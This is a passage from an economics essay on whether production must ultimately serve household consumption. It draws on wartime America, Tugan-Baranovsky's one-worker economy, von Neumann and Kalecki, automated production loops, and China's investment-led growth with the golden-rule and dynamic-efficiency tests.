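The averages also don't show the change in whose wants counted. The top tenth's share of income dropped from 45 percent in 1940 to 33 percent in 1945, according to Mason. Higgs agrees that many people at the bottom could gain even while the average fell. A rich family also could not legally outbid a poor one for rationed shoes. For rationed goods, link 4, the claim that purchases reflect needs, may have been stronger than in peacetime.

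### What became of the savings

Some firms still planned for their consumer market during the war. Rockoff reports that soap makers paid for a wartime campaign asking Americans to save cooking fat for explosives, though explosives needed only a small fraction of the country's fat. The soap makers feared that if the government rationed soap, people would get used to using less and would buy less after the war.

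The household market recovered quickly after the government removed most controls between late 1945 and 1947. Real consumption rose 12 percent in 1946, and the saving rate fell from 27.9 percent in 1944 to 6.3 percent in 1947. Even buyers with cash could have to wait a year for a car.

Brunet connects this boom to wartime saving by comparing counties. Where wartime saving per adult was 10 percent higher, the number of homes and the number of registered cars each grew by about 0.5 percent more, and refrigerators and modern bathrooms spread faster. Brunet does not treat this as proof of causation, because counties where people saved more may have differed in other ways. But counties with more war contracts showed no such pattern, so the war boom itself is unlikely to have been the cause. Household surveys also support the link to saving, since households that had bought a house in the past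 year were about 17 percentage points more likely than similar households to have reduced their bond holdings.

However, total holdings of war bonds and bank deposits stayed high after 1945. Some families cashed their bonds to buy houses while others kept accumulating them, and the share of households that owned bonds fell from 73 percent to 47 percent within a few years. The bigger change for households as a group was that they stopped saving a quarter of their income. Their wartime savings probably made that feel safe.

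This is good evidence that the government had postponed the link to households rather than cut it. Families kept a claim on future output, and firms competed to meet it as soon as they could. The factories could often return to civilian production too. According to Higgs, the government financed two thirds of wartime investment in manufacturing plant and equipment, and Mason cites an estimate that such plant made up about a quarter of private manufacturing capital in the late 1940s. In 1947 about half of the country's aluminium came from plants that the government had built for aircraft production.

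Households lost purchasing power by waiting, though. Consumer prices rose by about a third between 1945 and 1948, and five years of interest on a war bond made up less than half of that. Savings were also very unequal. A government survey reported in Time's *How Much Prosperity* found that the top fifth of earners held three quarters of savings and liquid assets, while the bottom 40 percent had saved only $1 billion during the war. Poorer families had few bonds to cash, so they needed a good job in 1946 to buy a car. More than 400,000 Americans had died in the armed forces and could not benefit when consumer goods returned.

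Not every industry went back to serving households. The historian Christopher Tassava notes that by 1945 aerospace and electronics leaned heavily towards defence, and atomic energy depended on it completely. Government purchases fell to 16 percent of GDP in 1947 but rose to 24.9 percent by 1953, after the Korean War and the Cold War brought new orders. Production shifted back towards households in 1946 because the government made a political decision to cut its purchases.

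### What a firm follows when the state is the buyer

A family can refuse to buy a car it dislikes, and eventually the carmaker has to notice. The same family pays for tanks through taxes whether it wants them or not, so the tank maker has no reason to care what the family thinks as long as the army is satisfied. The tank maker is still serving its customer, as described in link 1. But government purchases are final demand, so the chain of sales ends with the state, and whether the firm's work helps households depends on the state's aims.

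Households influence that in other ways. They vote, although a vote covers hundreds of issues at once and comes round only every few years. They pay taxes, so a government that lives on taxed wages loses revenue when its people become poor. And a government needs people to work and fight for it. In the fiscal year 1944, according to Higgs, about 40 percent of the American labour force was in the armed forces, employed by them, or making their supplies. A state that needs so many workers and soldiers has to keep them fed, even if it cares about nothing except winning. (A state that could live on taxes on AI profits would have less need to.)

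Rockoff describes the wartime United States as a functioning democracy in which concerns other than the war still counted, though they came second. For example, officials worried about how much fat people were eating and designed meat rationing to give each family enough.

One can argue that the tanks served households too. Simon Kuznets, a pioneer of national income accounting, normally counted government spending as part of national output only if it supplied consumers or added to productive capital. He made an exception for a war of survival, treating victory as a purpose at least as important as individual welfare. This is close to Hutt's claim that consumers in a total war want above all to win. Kuznets warned against extending the exception to ordinary times. Higgs rejects it even for the war, because he regards defence as upkeep, even when circumstances require more of it. With all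 military spending removed, his measure of output falls by 14 percent between 1941 and 1943, then rises by almost 27 percent in 1946.

Most Americans probably wanted to win the war more than they wanted new cars, but their purchases didn't show this. Finding out what people want the government to buy requires looking at elections, opinion polls or their willingness to put up with rationing, and the consumer-sovereignty argument doesn't rely on any of these.

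The better reply is that in peacetime governments also buy teachers' work, school buildings and clean water, which households use directly. A public school takes children whose parents could never have paid the fees, so the state can meet a need that the market would have left unmet for lack of effective demand. Some of this spending doesn't even appear in the government's share of output, since American statisticians count treatment paid for by Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, as household consumption. That share is therefore a poor measure, by itself, of how well an economy serves its people. A firm that sells reading software to schools may do more for poor families than one that sells games to rich ones. But mistakes are harder for users to correct when the government is the buyer. If the software is bad, the pupils can't cancel it, and their parents have to persuade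 a school board to do so.

Government purchases were 17.2 percent of American GDP in 2024, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, close to the share in 1939 and far below the share in 1944. Individual AI suppliers can depend much more heavily on government customers. Palantir, which sells data-analysis and AI software, reported in its 2024 annual accounts that about 55 percent of its $2.9 billion in revenue came from governments, some of them foreign. Those sales, roughly $1.6 billion, were small compared with the about $5 trillion of goods and services that American governments bought that year.

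## Tugan-Baranovsky's economy with one worker

In wartime America, the government replaced households as the main customer. The Russian economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky argued that firms can replace them too. He held that an economy can sell everything it makes, however little ordinary people consume, as long as firms keep buying machines and materials from one another in the right proportions. If he was right, link 2, the step from a firm's sales to household purchases, can fail even where the government buys nothing.

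Tugan-Baranovsky pushed the idea to its limit by supposing that machines replace every worker except one. That worker runs all the machinery, which makes new machines as well as consumption goods for the owners. The working class has disappeared, yet nothing goes unsold. If the owners decide to consume less and accumulate more, the economy makes fewer consumption goods and more coal and iron. Each year it uses up the previous year's coal and iron to produce even more, until the minerals run out.

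Many readers know this passage through Tugan's opponents. The Bolshevik leader Nikolai Bukharin (1925) quotes it in full in *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital*, citing page 212 of a fourth edition of Tugan's *Periodic Industrial Crises*, printed in Smolensk in 1923. Tugan died in 1919, so this edition was a reprint. The book began as a dissertation on English industrial crises, published in 1894, and Tugan heavily revised its theoretical chapters for later editions, as Allisson (2022) explains in *Tugan-Baranovsky and the West*. The third Russian edition, of 1914, already had the title that Bukharin cites, so the passage very probably dates from 1914 or earlier. Tugan had made the underlying claim by 1901, in the German edition, where Rosa Luxemburg found the statement she quotes in *The Accumulation of Capital*, that total consumption can fall while total demand for goods grows.

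Tugan studied England to understand Russia, where some doubted that capitalism could develop among people too poor to buy its products. He answered that capitalist production creates its own market. This is close to Say's argument that production supplies the means to buy, but Tugan stressed that the buyers need not be consumers.

Tugan-Baranovsky did not expect the one-worker economy to arrive. In *The Theory of Capitalist Development*, the American Marxist Paul Sweezy (1970) translates a passage in which Tugan calls the assumption arbitrary and unreal, and says he used it only to show that his theory holds even in an extreme case. His serious claim was that if firms divide production among industries in the right proportions, no fall in consumption can leave goods unsold.

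### Marx's two departments

Tugan took his method from the second volume of Karl Marx's *Capital*, which divides production into two departments. Department I makes means of production, such as coal, iron and machines, which firms use to make other things. Department II makes means of consumption, such as bread and shirts. Tugan added a third department for luxuries, but the argument works without it. The value of each department's output equals the value of the means of production it uses up, plus its wages and profit.

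In Marx's simplest example, with his figures divided by 100, Department I uses up 40 units of means of production, pays 10 in wages and earns 10 in profit, so its output is 60. Department II uses up 20, pays 5 and earns 5, so its output is 30. Department I's output exactly replaces the 60 units of means of production that the two departments use up, and workers and owners spend their combined income of 30 on Department II's output. Department I therefore trades 20 units of coal and machines for 20 units of Department II's bread and shirts. The economy doesn't grow, because the owners consume all their profit.

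In Tugan's case, owners reinvest and replace workers at the same time. Here is a small version with invented numbers. Prices stay fixed, each worker earns one unit a year, and firms sell their whole output at the end of each year for use in the next.

| Year | Means of production used up | Wages | Profit | Total output | Means of production made | Consumption goods made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
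| 1 | 100 | 90 | 30 | 220 | 120 | 100 |
| 2 | 120 | 80 | 45 | 245 | 155 | 90 |
| 3 | 155 | 70 | 60 | 285 | 205 | 80 |

At the end of year 1, firms buy all 120 units of means of production to use in year 2. They also hire 80 workers for year 2, ten fewer than before. Those workers buy 80 of the 100 units of consumption goods, and the owners buy the other 20. At the end of year 2, the firms buy all 155 units of means of production, 70 workers buy 70 units of consumption goods, and the owners again buy 20, so all output sells in both years.

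Between year 1 and year 3, total output rises by about 30 percent while the output of consumption goods falls by 20 percent. Total output includes the materials that firms use up, but the economy's income also rises. Income is wages plus profit, which avoids double counting those materials, and it goes from 120 to 125 to 130. A national accountant would therefore report growth of about 4 percent a year. Over the same period, consumption goods fall from 100 to 80 and net investment rises from 20 to 50.

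If firms kept cutting ten workers a year, only ten would be left in year 9, and the owners would still be consuming 20 units. The table has no row for the 80 people who would have lost their jobs. They would have no income, so their needs would not affect what the economy produces.

### An exercise on paper

Nearly every Marxist who wrote about this theory rejected it. Sweezy's survey includes Louis Boudin, who called it an utter absurdity, and Rudolf Hilferding, who called it Marxism gone crazy. These critics all held that production must in the end serve human consumption, so they agreed with Rothbard on link 2.

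Sweezy noticed that this was hard to reconcile with Marx, who had insisted that capitalists produce to expand their wealth and not to satisfy wants. He argued that both statements are true, and that the conflict between them is the basic contradiction of capitalism. Production has no purpose without consumption, but capitalists try to expand it regardless.

Two American economists outside the Marxist tradition accepted the arithmetic more readily. John Bates Clark imagined owners who build mills to make more mills forever, and said this would cause no glut, though he called the case unreal. Frank Knight wrote in 1936 that a society that saved all its income could use all its productive capacity to make new capital goods.

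Luxemburg objected that Tugan had mistaken arithmetic for evidence. His columns balance, however far the table is extended, because he chose numbers that balance. Her objection is fair, and it applies equally to the table above. But a single consistent example in which everything sells is enough to refute the claim that falling consumption must leave goods unsold, though it doesn't show that real firms would ever invest this way.

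Tugan also cited evidence from the industrial countries, where mining and machine-making were growing faster than the industries that served consumers. He concluded that human consumption mattered less and less. Luxemburg replied that this happens wherever labour becomes more productive, because people then spend more of their working time making tools and less making final products. She expected the trend to go further under socialism, because a capitalist buys a machine only if it costs less than the wages it saves, whereas a socialist economy would use any machine that saved more labour than it took to build. Bukharin agreed with her on this. Machine-making can grow faster than consumer industries even in an economy that serves consumers very well, so its faster growth is poor evidence that production no longer depends on consumers.

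Karl Kautsky, the leading theorist of German Social Democracy, reviewed Tugan's book in *Theories of Crises* (1902). By Luxemburg's account, Kautsky objected that Tugan's most startling result, growth with falling consumption, held only for the moment an economy switches from standing still to growing. That may be true of Tugan's own figures, but in the example above consumption keeps falling as long as machines keep replacing workers.

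Kautsky also thought that Tugan had focused too much on the old industrial countries. Hundreds of businesses may contribute to a single shirt, including those that make the rails, steam engines and wagons that carry the cotton to port. If England builds the engines and another country sews the shirts, England can seem to be making machines for their own sake. This is a good reason not to judge from one country's accounts, but it doesn't affect the thought experiment, which includes no other country.

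### What the coal and iron are for

Bukharin complained that Tugan counted the coal a new machine burns but forgot the goods it makes. People build machines for particular purposes, so more iron for looms and breweries means more cloth and beer later.

He concluded that Tugan had to choose between two possibilities. If coal and iron go into looms, breweries and railways, a great expansion will end in a flood of consumer goods, and the economy will crash if nobody can buy them. If coal and iron serve only to produce more coal and iron, production has no connection with human consumption, and the last worker might as well do nothing.

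The crash is a real danger when an investment boom builds factories for consumer goods, but Tugan's owners avoid it by shrinking Department II and putting the new iron into mines. How easily they could do this depends on whether their machines can be used in both departments. A loom is no use in a mine, but a steam engine that drives looms can also pump water out of a mine shaft, so owners can keep it at work in Department I for as long as they like.

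Being pointless for everyone outside it does not make a circle of coal and iron impossible. Bukharin concedes that such a circle could never suffer a general glut. He compares it to a swing whose two ends cannot rise together, since too much iron would mean too little coal. So if firms got into such a circle, unsold goods would not force them out. Bukharin's choice of example also leaves out the case Tugan described first, in which most of the output goes round the circle but some goes to the owners, who would therefore not find the economy pointless.

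Bukharin also argued that Tugan's position contradicted marginal utility theory, which Tugan himself accepted and, according to Allisson, had introduced to Russia. In the Austrian version of that theory, coal and iron get their value from the consumption goods they help to make. Coal that will never contribute to a pair of boots should then be worth nothing, so Tugan had to explain why anyone would pay for it.

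### Can such an economy reproduce itself?

The mathematician John von Neumann (1945) gave a general proof, which Tugan's tables lacked, in *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*. He first presented the paper at Princeton in 1932. It describes an economy in which firms make goods out of each other's goods, possibly in a circle. Workers consume only necessities, which count as one more input to production, like fuel. Owners reinvest everything else. Von Neumann also assumed that doubling all inputs doubles output, and that natural resources and labour never run short.

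Suppose there are several goods and several methods of production. Method i uses up a quantity aᵢⱼ of good j and yields a quantity bᵢⱼ of it one period later. Let xᵢ be the scale on which firms use method i, and let α be the factor by which the whole economy grows each period. Then for every good:

α Σᵢ aᵢⱼxᵢ ≤ Σᵢ bᵢⱼxᵢ

In words, firms cannot use more of a good in the next period than they produced in this one. If they produce more than they can use, its price is zero. Now let yⱼ be the price of good j, and let β be one plus the rate of interest. For every method:

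β Σⱼ aᵢⱼyⱼ ≥ Σⱼ bᵢⱼyⱼ

No method earns more than the rate of interest, and firms don't use methods that earn less. Von Neumann proved that these conditions always have a solution, that α equals β, and that only one value of α is possible. An economy with productive methods can therefore expand steadily, with positive prices and a positive return, while nobody consumes anything beyond workers' necessities.

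Two companies that sell only to each other show how this works. Suppose a coal company starts the year with 100 tonnes of iron, which it wears out as tools and rails while digging 242 tonnes of coal. An iron company starts with 220 tonnes of coal and uses it to make 110 tonnes of iron. If a tonne of iron costs 2.2 tonnes of coal, the two companies can swap their entire outputs. The coal company then starts the next year with 110 tonnes of iron and the iron company with 242 tonnes of coal, so each has 10 percent more than before. They can repeat this every year, each earning 10 percent without outside customers.

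The example also addresses Bukharin's argument about value. The iron company will buy coal to make iron, and the coal company will buy iron to mine coal, so both goods have a price even though neither ever contributes to a pair of boots.

Under these assumptions, then, such an economy can reproduce itself. The least realistic assumption is probably the one about natural resources, since growth of 10 percent a year multiplies output by nearly 14,000 in a century. Tugan was right to mention that the minerals would run out.

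To keep the problem simple, von Neumann assumed that owners reinvest all their profit, without explaining why they would. The Japanese economist Michio Morishima later added owners who consume part of their profit, a version that HET Website's *Von Neumann System with Consumption* describes. If the owners of the coal and iron companies took half of the profit for themselves, the companies would still earn 10 percent but would grow by only 5 percent. Both cases are mathematically sound, and which one applies depends on what owners want.

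### Would anyone choose it?

The Polish economist Michał Kalecki took up that question in a 1967 essay, reprinted in *Selected Essays on the Dynamics of the Capitalist Economy* (1971). He accepted that firms can sell their whole output at any level of consumption if investment is large enough. But he thought Tugan was wrong to treat this possibility as what actually happens. Tugan never explained why owners would keep investing that much.

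The gap is serious because each owner's profit depends on what the other owners do. Kalecki had shown in 1933 that if workers spend all their wages, owners as a group earn exactly what they spend on their own consumption and on investment. In year 3 of the table, for example, the owners earn 60. Of this, 20 comes from their own consumption and 40 from raising their spending on materials, machines and wages from 225 for year 3 to 265 for year 4. If they had become nervous and spent only 225 again, goods worth 40 would have gone unsold and profit would have been 20.

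Owners as a group would therefore benefit from investing boldly, but each decides only for themselves. Kalecki made this point in criticising Luxemburg, who had argued that capitalists would have no reason to expand because they would see no final market for their extra goods. He wrote that capitalists do many things as a class but certainly do not invest as a class, and that if they did, they might do it just as Tugan prescribed.

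Kalecki gave an example of how the process can fail. Owners expand their capital by 4 percent a year and another 3 percent wears out, so they invest 7 percent of it each year. Sales grow in step with capacity, and nobody has a reason to stop. Then the owners become slightly more cautious and invest 6 percent. If capital is 1,000, investment falls from 70 to 60. Kalecki assumed that investment, owners' consumption and wages stay in the same proportions. If owners had been consuming 30 and workers 200, total income falls from 300 to about 257. The cut of 10 in investment reduces income by 43 because people who would have built machines lose their jobs and buy less, and so do the people who would have sold to them. With factories idle, owners no longer want to invest even 6 percent. Nothing restores the old rate of growth, and the economy may end up fluctuating around zero growth.

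Tugan was famous for explaining economic crises. Besomi (2006), in *'Marxism Gone Mad'*, separates Tugan's theory of markets, which covers the conditions under which an economy can expand, from his theory of crises, which covers how a disturbance spreads and why crises recur. But Tugan believed that an economy roughly returns to the right proportions after each crisis, and nothing in Kalecki's example would make it do so.

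Kalecki thought owners keep investing mainly because of new technology, since an owner who invests today expects an advantage over those who invested yesterday. In Tugan's case, each mine owner may buy better machines just to keep up with the others, and the economy fills with mines and machines even though no owner wanted that result. Kalecki also thought that government arms orders played a leading role in supporting demand in the America of his day. He found it even more absurd to make jobs depend on weapons than on machines that make machines.

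Kalecki did admire Tugan's point that, in an economy that runs on profit, producing coal and steel is as justified as producing bread if it is profitable. A mine owner who has a paying customer doesn't check whether the chain of sales ends with a household. Kalecki therefore gives the consumer-sovereignty argument only limited support. On his account, an economy like Tugan's would be fragile because owners might lose confidence in each other, and consumers would have no special power to stop it.

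### The steel company and the robot company

Scott Alexander's 2016 Slate Star Codex essay describes a production loop that doesn't depend on anyone's confidence. One company makes mining robots from steel, and another uses such robots to produce steel. Each sells its product for money, or for the other company's product if that is cheap enough. Alexander imagines the two settling into a stable exchange and filling the universe with steel and robots, whether or not anyone else wants either.

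This is the coal and iron circle with different goods. Later writers have extended the idea to entire networks of automated firms. Official statistics would show little sign of a problem, because robots that a mining company buys count as investment, so GDP would grow as the loop grew.

Automated purchasing changes Kalecki's objection. A human owner wonders whether anyone will buy next year's steel, and a pessimistic answer can turn 7 percent into 6. The companies in Alexander's loop follow a fixed rule about price and make no forecasts, so pessimism can't stop them. Two companies with matching rules can invest in step without agreeing to, and they keep trading as long as prices stay within the rules' limits. But a more sophisticated purchasing system that predicts sales and cuts orders when it expects weak sales would bring the instability back. Automation helps the loop survive only if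 the rules are fairly simple, or if each system correctly predicts that the other will keep buying.

Simple rules can also go wrong in ways that no person would. Alexander points to two algorithms that accidentally drove the price of a book on fly genetics above $20 million. This can happen if one seller's program always sets its price 25 percent above the rival's, and the rival's program always sets its price 1 percent below the first seller's. Each round raises both prices by almost 24 percent, so a $100 book passes $20 million after 58 rounds.

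It is a real example of an accidental loop, but raising prices costs nothing. A production loop has to keep delivering steel and robots, which also takes electricity, land, spare parts and chips. The two companies would have to make these themselves or buy them with money earned from a customer outside the loop. A loop without outsiders would have to contain a large part of a modern economy. Alexander said he didn't know whether that could happen, though he noted that one such loop would be enough.

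He thought such a loop would arise only by accident, since nobody would have a good reason to pay to set it up. But two companies could also gradually form one after starting with ordinary customers. If the steel company already sells 95 percent of its output to the robot company, losing its other customers might hardly change its plans.

Its owners would have more reason to object, and as long as people own the steel company, they can demand dividends and spend them on things they want, which takes resources out of the loop. Tugan's coal and iron economy works only if its owners prefer more iron to anything else they could buy, year after year. Marx compared the ideal capitalist to a miser, but he also noticed that capitalists tend to start enjoying their wealth as it grows. An automated fund that owned both companies and reinvested every payment would not develop a taste for consumption,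 though whoever owned the fund could still tell it to pay out.

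## China since 2000: growth led by investment

China, a real economy with markets, has gone some way in the direction of Tugan-Baranovsky's hypothetical one. In 2000, Chinese households bought a little under half of the country's output, and investment took a little over a third. By 2010 the household share had fallen to 34.9 percent, the lowest since at least 1952, according to CEIC's *China Consumo privado:% do PIB*. Investment reached a record 46.6 percent of GDP in 2011, according to CEIC's *China Investment*. By 2024 the household share had recovered to 39.9 percent and investment had fallen to 40.6 percent. The IMF's *People's Republic of China 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026) estimates investment at 38.8 percent for 2025.

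Household consumption averages about 60 percent of GDP worldwide, according to the Hinrich Foundation's *China structural slowdown*. The median country invests roughly 20 to 25 percent of GDP, according to *Why Investment‑Led Growth Lowers Chinese Living Standards* (2024), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog. China has been among the top 5 percent of countries for investment every year since 1992. Its economy grew faster than almost any other over that period, so a low household share can last for decades without stopping growth.

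### Households gained, but less than they could have

Although consumption was a small share of China's fast-growing economy, it also grew fast. Adjusted for inflation, it rose from $1.07 trillion in 1995 to $10.24 trillion in 2024, or about 8 percent a year, according to NationStat's *China Final consumption expenditure*, which uses World Bank data. The figure includes services that the government provides, such as schools, but households plainly gained a great deal. This growth is the best evidence that Chinese investment served consumers.

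The case against investment-led growth is that Chinese households consume less than the country's income would suggest. Liberty Street Economics reports that China's income per person is at about the 60th percentile of countries, but its household consumption per person, about $8,300 a year, is only at the 45th. The 60th percentile for consumption is about $13,700. Brazilians consume almost a third more than Chinese people, on incomes almost 20 percent lower. Counting government services as consumption doesn't improve China's rank.

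Some economists reply that official figures understate Chinese consumption, partly because statisticians long valued owner-occupied homes at building cost instead of market rent. Stephen Roach, in *China's Failed Rebalancing*, concedes that this may be technically right, but points out that the household share, adjusted or not, is no higher than in 2007, when Wen Jiabao, then China's premier, first raised the problem and promised to change it.

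### What held household purchasing power down

How much households can buy depends on their share of national income and how much of it they save. If they receive 60 percent and save a third of it, they buy 40 percent of output. If they saved only a tenth, they would still buy only 54 percent. *No Quick Fixes*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, similarly argues that low and very unequal household incomes hold consumption back and that lower saving alone would not be enough.

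For years the government capped the interest banks could pay savers, which reduced household incomes. If a family deposits money at 2 percent while prices rise by 3 percent, its savings buy about 1 percent less after a year. The bank can lend that money cheaply to a state steel company, which may then build a plant that would not be worth building at a higher rate. Low interest also makes it harder to save for a fixed goal, such as a flat, so some families have to put more aside.

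China's household registration system, or hukou, has tied people to their place of origin since the 1950s (Business Day, *IMF urges China to make ‘brave choices’*, 2025). Villagers who move to a large city for work can earn a city wage but have less access to social benefits than registered residents, so they have good reason to save in case they fall ill or lose their jobs. The IMF calculates that granting urban registration to 100 million of these migrants, about half the total, would raise consumption by 1 percent of GDP.

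Limited social insurance has the same effect in the countryside. According to the IMF, doubling social spending in the more rural regions would cost 1 percent of GDP a year and raise private consumption by 1.8 percent of GDP. The IMF expects registration reform and higher social spending together to raise consumption's share of GDP by up to 3 percentage points, a small part of the 20-point gap with the world average. Chinese officials agree that consumption should rise, but they attribute much of households' saving to culture, demography and the country's stage of development, which change slowly.

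Local governments also had their own reasons to build. Economic growth helped officials' careers, and a new road or housing estate adds to output in the year it is built, whatever happens to it later. Local governments sold land to developers and borrowed through companies they had set up for the purpose. Kenneth Rogoff and Yuanchen Yang concluded in 2024 that China can no longer rely on construction for growth or local revenue, according to SCCEI's *Overbuilt?*, a Stanford research brief.

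Housing makes the investment share harder to interpret because it counts as investment but is built for households to live in. Housing investment fell from 12.3 percent of GDP in 2020 to 6.1 percent in 2025. The IMF estimates that finishing the homes troubled developers have already sold would cost the government around 5 percent of GDP. The buyers had purchasing power and used it, but they are still waiting for their homes.

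### Does the building pay for itself?

Michael Pettis, a finance professor at Peking University when the debate took shape, is the best-known critic of investment-led growth in China. Suppose a city borrows 100 million yuan for a bridge that will bring 60 million in benefits. GDP rises by 100 million while the workers build it, just as it would for a useful bridge. But the benefits fall 40 million short of the amount borrowed, and savers or taxpayers usually cover the difference. If enough projects are like this, debt grows faster than the economy's ability to repay it. Pettis (2016), in *Rebalancing, Wealth Transfers, and the Growth of Chinese Debt*, estimated that China could grow at not much above 2 to 3 percent without an unsustainable rise in debt.

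The debt of households, firms and government has kept rising, from 272 percent of GDP in 2020 to 313 percent in 2025, according to the IMF. But Pettis had already been giving this warning for ten years by 2016, and China's official growth rate has been 5 percent or more in most years since, which suggests that an unsustainable process can continue for a long time when the state owns the largest banks.

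Yicai Global's *Is China's Investment Really That Unproductive?* responds to Pettis by dividing the growth rate by investment's share of GDP, a simple ratio meant to show how much an extra unit of capital adds to output. The ratio fell from 25 percent in the early 2000s to 14 percent more recently, but was still higher than in other countries.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. The calculation credits investment with all growth, including growth that came from better technology or from farm workers taking factory jobs. It also counts the useless bridge as growth. And it relies on official data, which many economists doubt. Rhodium Group's *China's Economy Rightsizing 2025 Looking Ahead to 2026* (2025) estimates that the economy grew by only 2.5 to 3 percent in 2025. With the official investment share, that would bring the result down to about 7 percent. (Rhodium disagrees most with the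 official figures on investment, so the right share to divide by may be lower too.)

A better defence of high investment is that poor countries need capital. Bai, Hsieh and Qian estimated in *The Return to Capital in China* (2006) that capital had earned about 20 percent a year since 1998, which did not look low by world standards. China then had little capital per worker, so there was still plenty worth building. But at a similar stage, South Korea and Taiwan invested 28 and 26 percent of GDP, compared with 45 percent in China in 2015–2019, according to the Lowy Institute's *China's high investment rate*. Tervala and Watson estimated in *Inefficiency unveiled* (2026) that only 43 percent of China's public investment spending adds to its stock of public capital, compared with 73 percent in a typical emerging economy. The defence probably held in 2000, but it is much harder to make for the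 years after the government's huge construction stimulus of 2008.

Pettis (2013) argued that China's problem is its rapid credit growth and that low consumption is only a symptom. Counting unrecorded restaurant meals would raise measured consumption, but it would not help borrowers repay loans that funded bad investments.

### Sales to households abroad

Some Chinese output went to consumers in other countries. When a family in Ohio buys a Chinese toaster, the factory's chain of sales ends with a household, so link 2 holds even though the customers and the workers live in different countries. Exports were 36.0 percent of China's GDP in 2006 and 18.4 percent in 2019, according to the European Parliament Think Tank's *China's final consumption expenditure* (2020). These shares overstate how much Chinese work served foreign families, because many exports contain imported parts and some are machines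 that foreign firms buy.

Exports also absorb output when investment falls and households don't buy more. A country's saving either pays for investment at home or goes abroad as a surplus with other countries. In the IMF's figures for 2025, China saved 42.1 percent of GDP and invested 38.8 percent, leaving a surplus of 3.3 percent. Two years earlier, it had saved 42.6 percent and invested 41.1 percent. As the housing slump deepened, investment fell by 2.3 points and saving by only half a point, so most of the output that builders no longer used went to foreigners rather than Chinese households. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Rebalancing and growth arithmetic of Chinese adjustment* (2011), Pettis argued that low household consumption forces a country to have high investment and a trade surplus.

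In return, China gets claims on other countries, including $3.7 trillion in official reserves. Like American war bonds, these could pay for consumption later, though the state holds the reserves, not families. But other countries will buy only so much. Pettis argues in *What Will It Take for China's GDP to Grow at 4–5 Percent* that unless China shifts towards consumption, growing 4–5 percent a year would require other major economies to shrink their own investment and manufacturing shares, which he thinks is very unlikely.

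Chinese state media present the recent figures more favorably. People's Daily's *74.8%* (2026) reports that domestic demand supplied 74.8 percent of growth in the first three quarters of 2026. But domestic demand includes investment, so this figure doesn't show how much growth came from consumers, and net exports still supplied about a quarter. Retail sales of goods and services rose only 2.5 percent in the first ten months of the year.

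### The golden rule of saving

A country can invest too much even if every bridge it builds is useful. Machines wear out, and each additional machine tends to add less to output than the one before, so at some point the extra output no longer covers the cost of keeping the extra machines in repair. The golden rule saving rate is the rate that gives the highest lasting consumption. If a country keeps saving more than that, its consumption stays lower than it could be.

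The economist Robert Solow's growth model shows where that point lies. Let k be capital per worker, and suppose that output per worker is

y = k^(1/3)

so eight times as much capital only doubles output. People save and invest a share s of output. Each year a fraction d of the capital has to be made good, because machines wear out and new workers need equipment. Capital per worker stops changing when new investment just covers this:

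s × k^(1/3) = d × k

Solving for k and putting it back into the first equation gives y = √(s/d). Consumption is the part of output that people don't save, so

c = (1 − s) × √(s/d)

Since d is the same at every saving rate, lasting consumption is proportional to (1 − s)√s, which is highest when s is one third.

| Saving rate | Output (rate of one third = 100) | Consumption (rate of one third = 100) |
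|---|---|---|
| 20% | 77 | 93 |
| 25% | 87 | 97 |
| 33.3% | 100 | 100 |
| 40% | 110 | 99 |
| 45% | 116 | 96 |
| 60% | 134 | 80 |

A country that saves 60 percent of its income produces a third more than one that saves 33 percent, but its people consume 20 percent less. Better technology would raise output and consumption in both countries over time without changing these percentage differences.

In the table, China's investment rates of 40 to 45 percent reduce lasting consumption by only 1 to 4 percent, but most of the loss comes earlier, while people wait for the capital to build up. Liberty Street Economics used a similar model to compare holding China's investment share steady with lowering it gradually to 25 percent by 2040. With less investment, GDP would be about 6.5 percent lower by 2035, but consumption per person would be almost 25 percent higher. Consumption would still be about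 6 percent higher in 2070, and consumption on the high-investment path would not catch up until after 2120, too late for today's factory workers to benefit.

The golden rule rate equals the exponent in the first equation, so with an exponent of 1/2 instead of 1/3, the rate would be 50 percent and China would never have exceeded it. Economists therefore need a test that doesn't assume a value for the exponent.

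### Does capital give back more than it absorbs?

Abel, Mankiw and colleagues (1989), in *Assessing Dynamic Efficiency*, proposed a test of whether a country has too much capital. It compares the income that capital earns, including profit, rent and interest, with spending on new investment. National accountants already measure both. If capital income always exceeds investment, capital adds to consumption and the economy passes the test. If investment always exceeds capital income, the country has too much capital.

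A sink is wasteful because people could consume more today without anyone ever having to consume less. Suppose they invest slightly less this year and consume the difference. Next year's output will be a little lower, but they can cut that year's investment by the same amount and consume as much as they would have anyway. They can do the same every year after that. Abel and colleagues proved that in a sink these cuts become an ever smaller proportion of total investment, so people never have to reduce consumption to make up for them.

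The United States passed the test in every year from 1929 to 1985, with capital income exceeding investment by at least 8 percent of national product. Japan invested much more but also passed. In 1984, its investment was 28 percent of national product and its capital income was 38 percent.

China seems to fail the test for dynamic efficiency. Luo, Kinugasa and Kajitani (2018), in *Dynamic efficiency in world economy*, found that its capital income this century fell short of investment by an average of 4.89 percent of GDP, the worst result among the major economies they examined. They found that China failed throughout 1992–2014, even before they removed land rents and the labour income of the self-employed, which make capital look more productive than it is. Chen, in *Research on Economic Dynamic Efficiency of China*, applied the same test and found no significant problem before 2008 and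 only a slight one afterwards. The 20 percent return on capital that Bai and colleagues estimated also suggests that China passed in the earlier years. The result probably depends heavily on how researchers divide China's income between labour and capital, which is difficult in a country with so many family businesses.

Even a clear failure of the test would need careful interpretation. A free road can save drivers a lot of time without earning any profit, so the test includes its cost but misses much of its benefit. Monopoly profits cause the opposite error, making capital look more productive than it is. The result also strictly applies only to an economy that continues in the same way forever, so a poor country that builds very fast for thirty years and then slows down could fail the test every year without having wasted anything. China's investment share has already fallen by nearly 8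 percentage points since 2011, though falling prices have also been squeezing profits. According to the Dallas Fed, 29 percent of firms in electrical machinery were losing money in 2024–25.

### Whether investment has to reach consumers

Investment usually serves consumption, because owners want to enjoy their wealth and lenders want their money back, but it doesn't have to. In Solow's model, a country can save 60 percent of its output forever, sell everything it makes and keep every machine running. With steady technical progress, its consumption would grow as fast as its output. Its people would get richer every year, but they would always consume a fifth less than they could have. Nothing in the model would push the saving rate back down. Growing consumption therefore doesn't prove that investment is serving consumers well.

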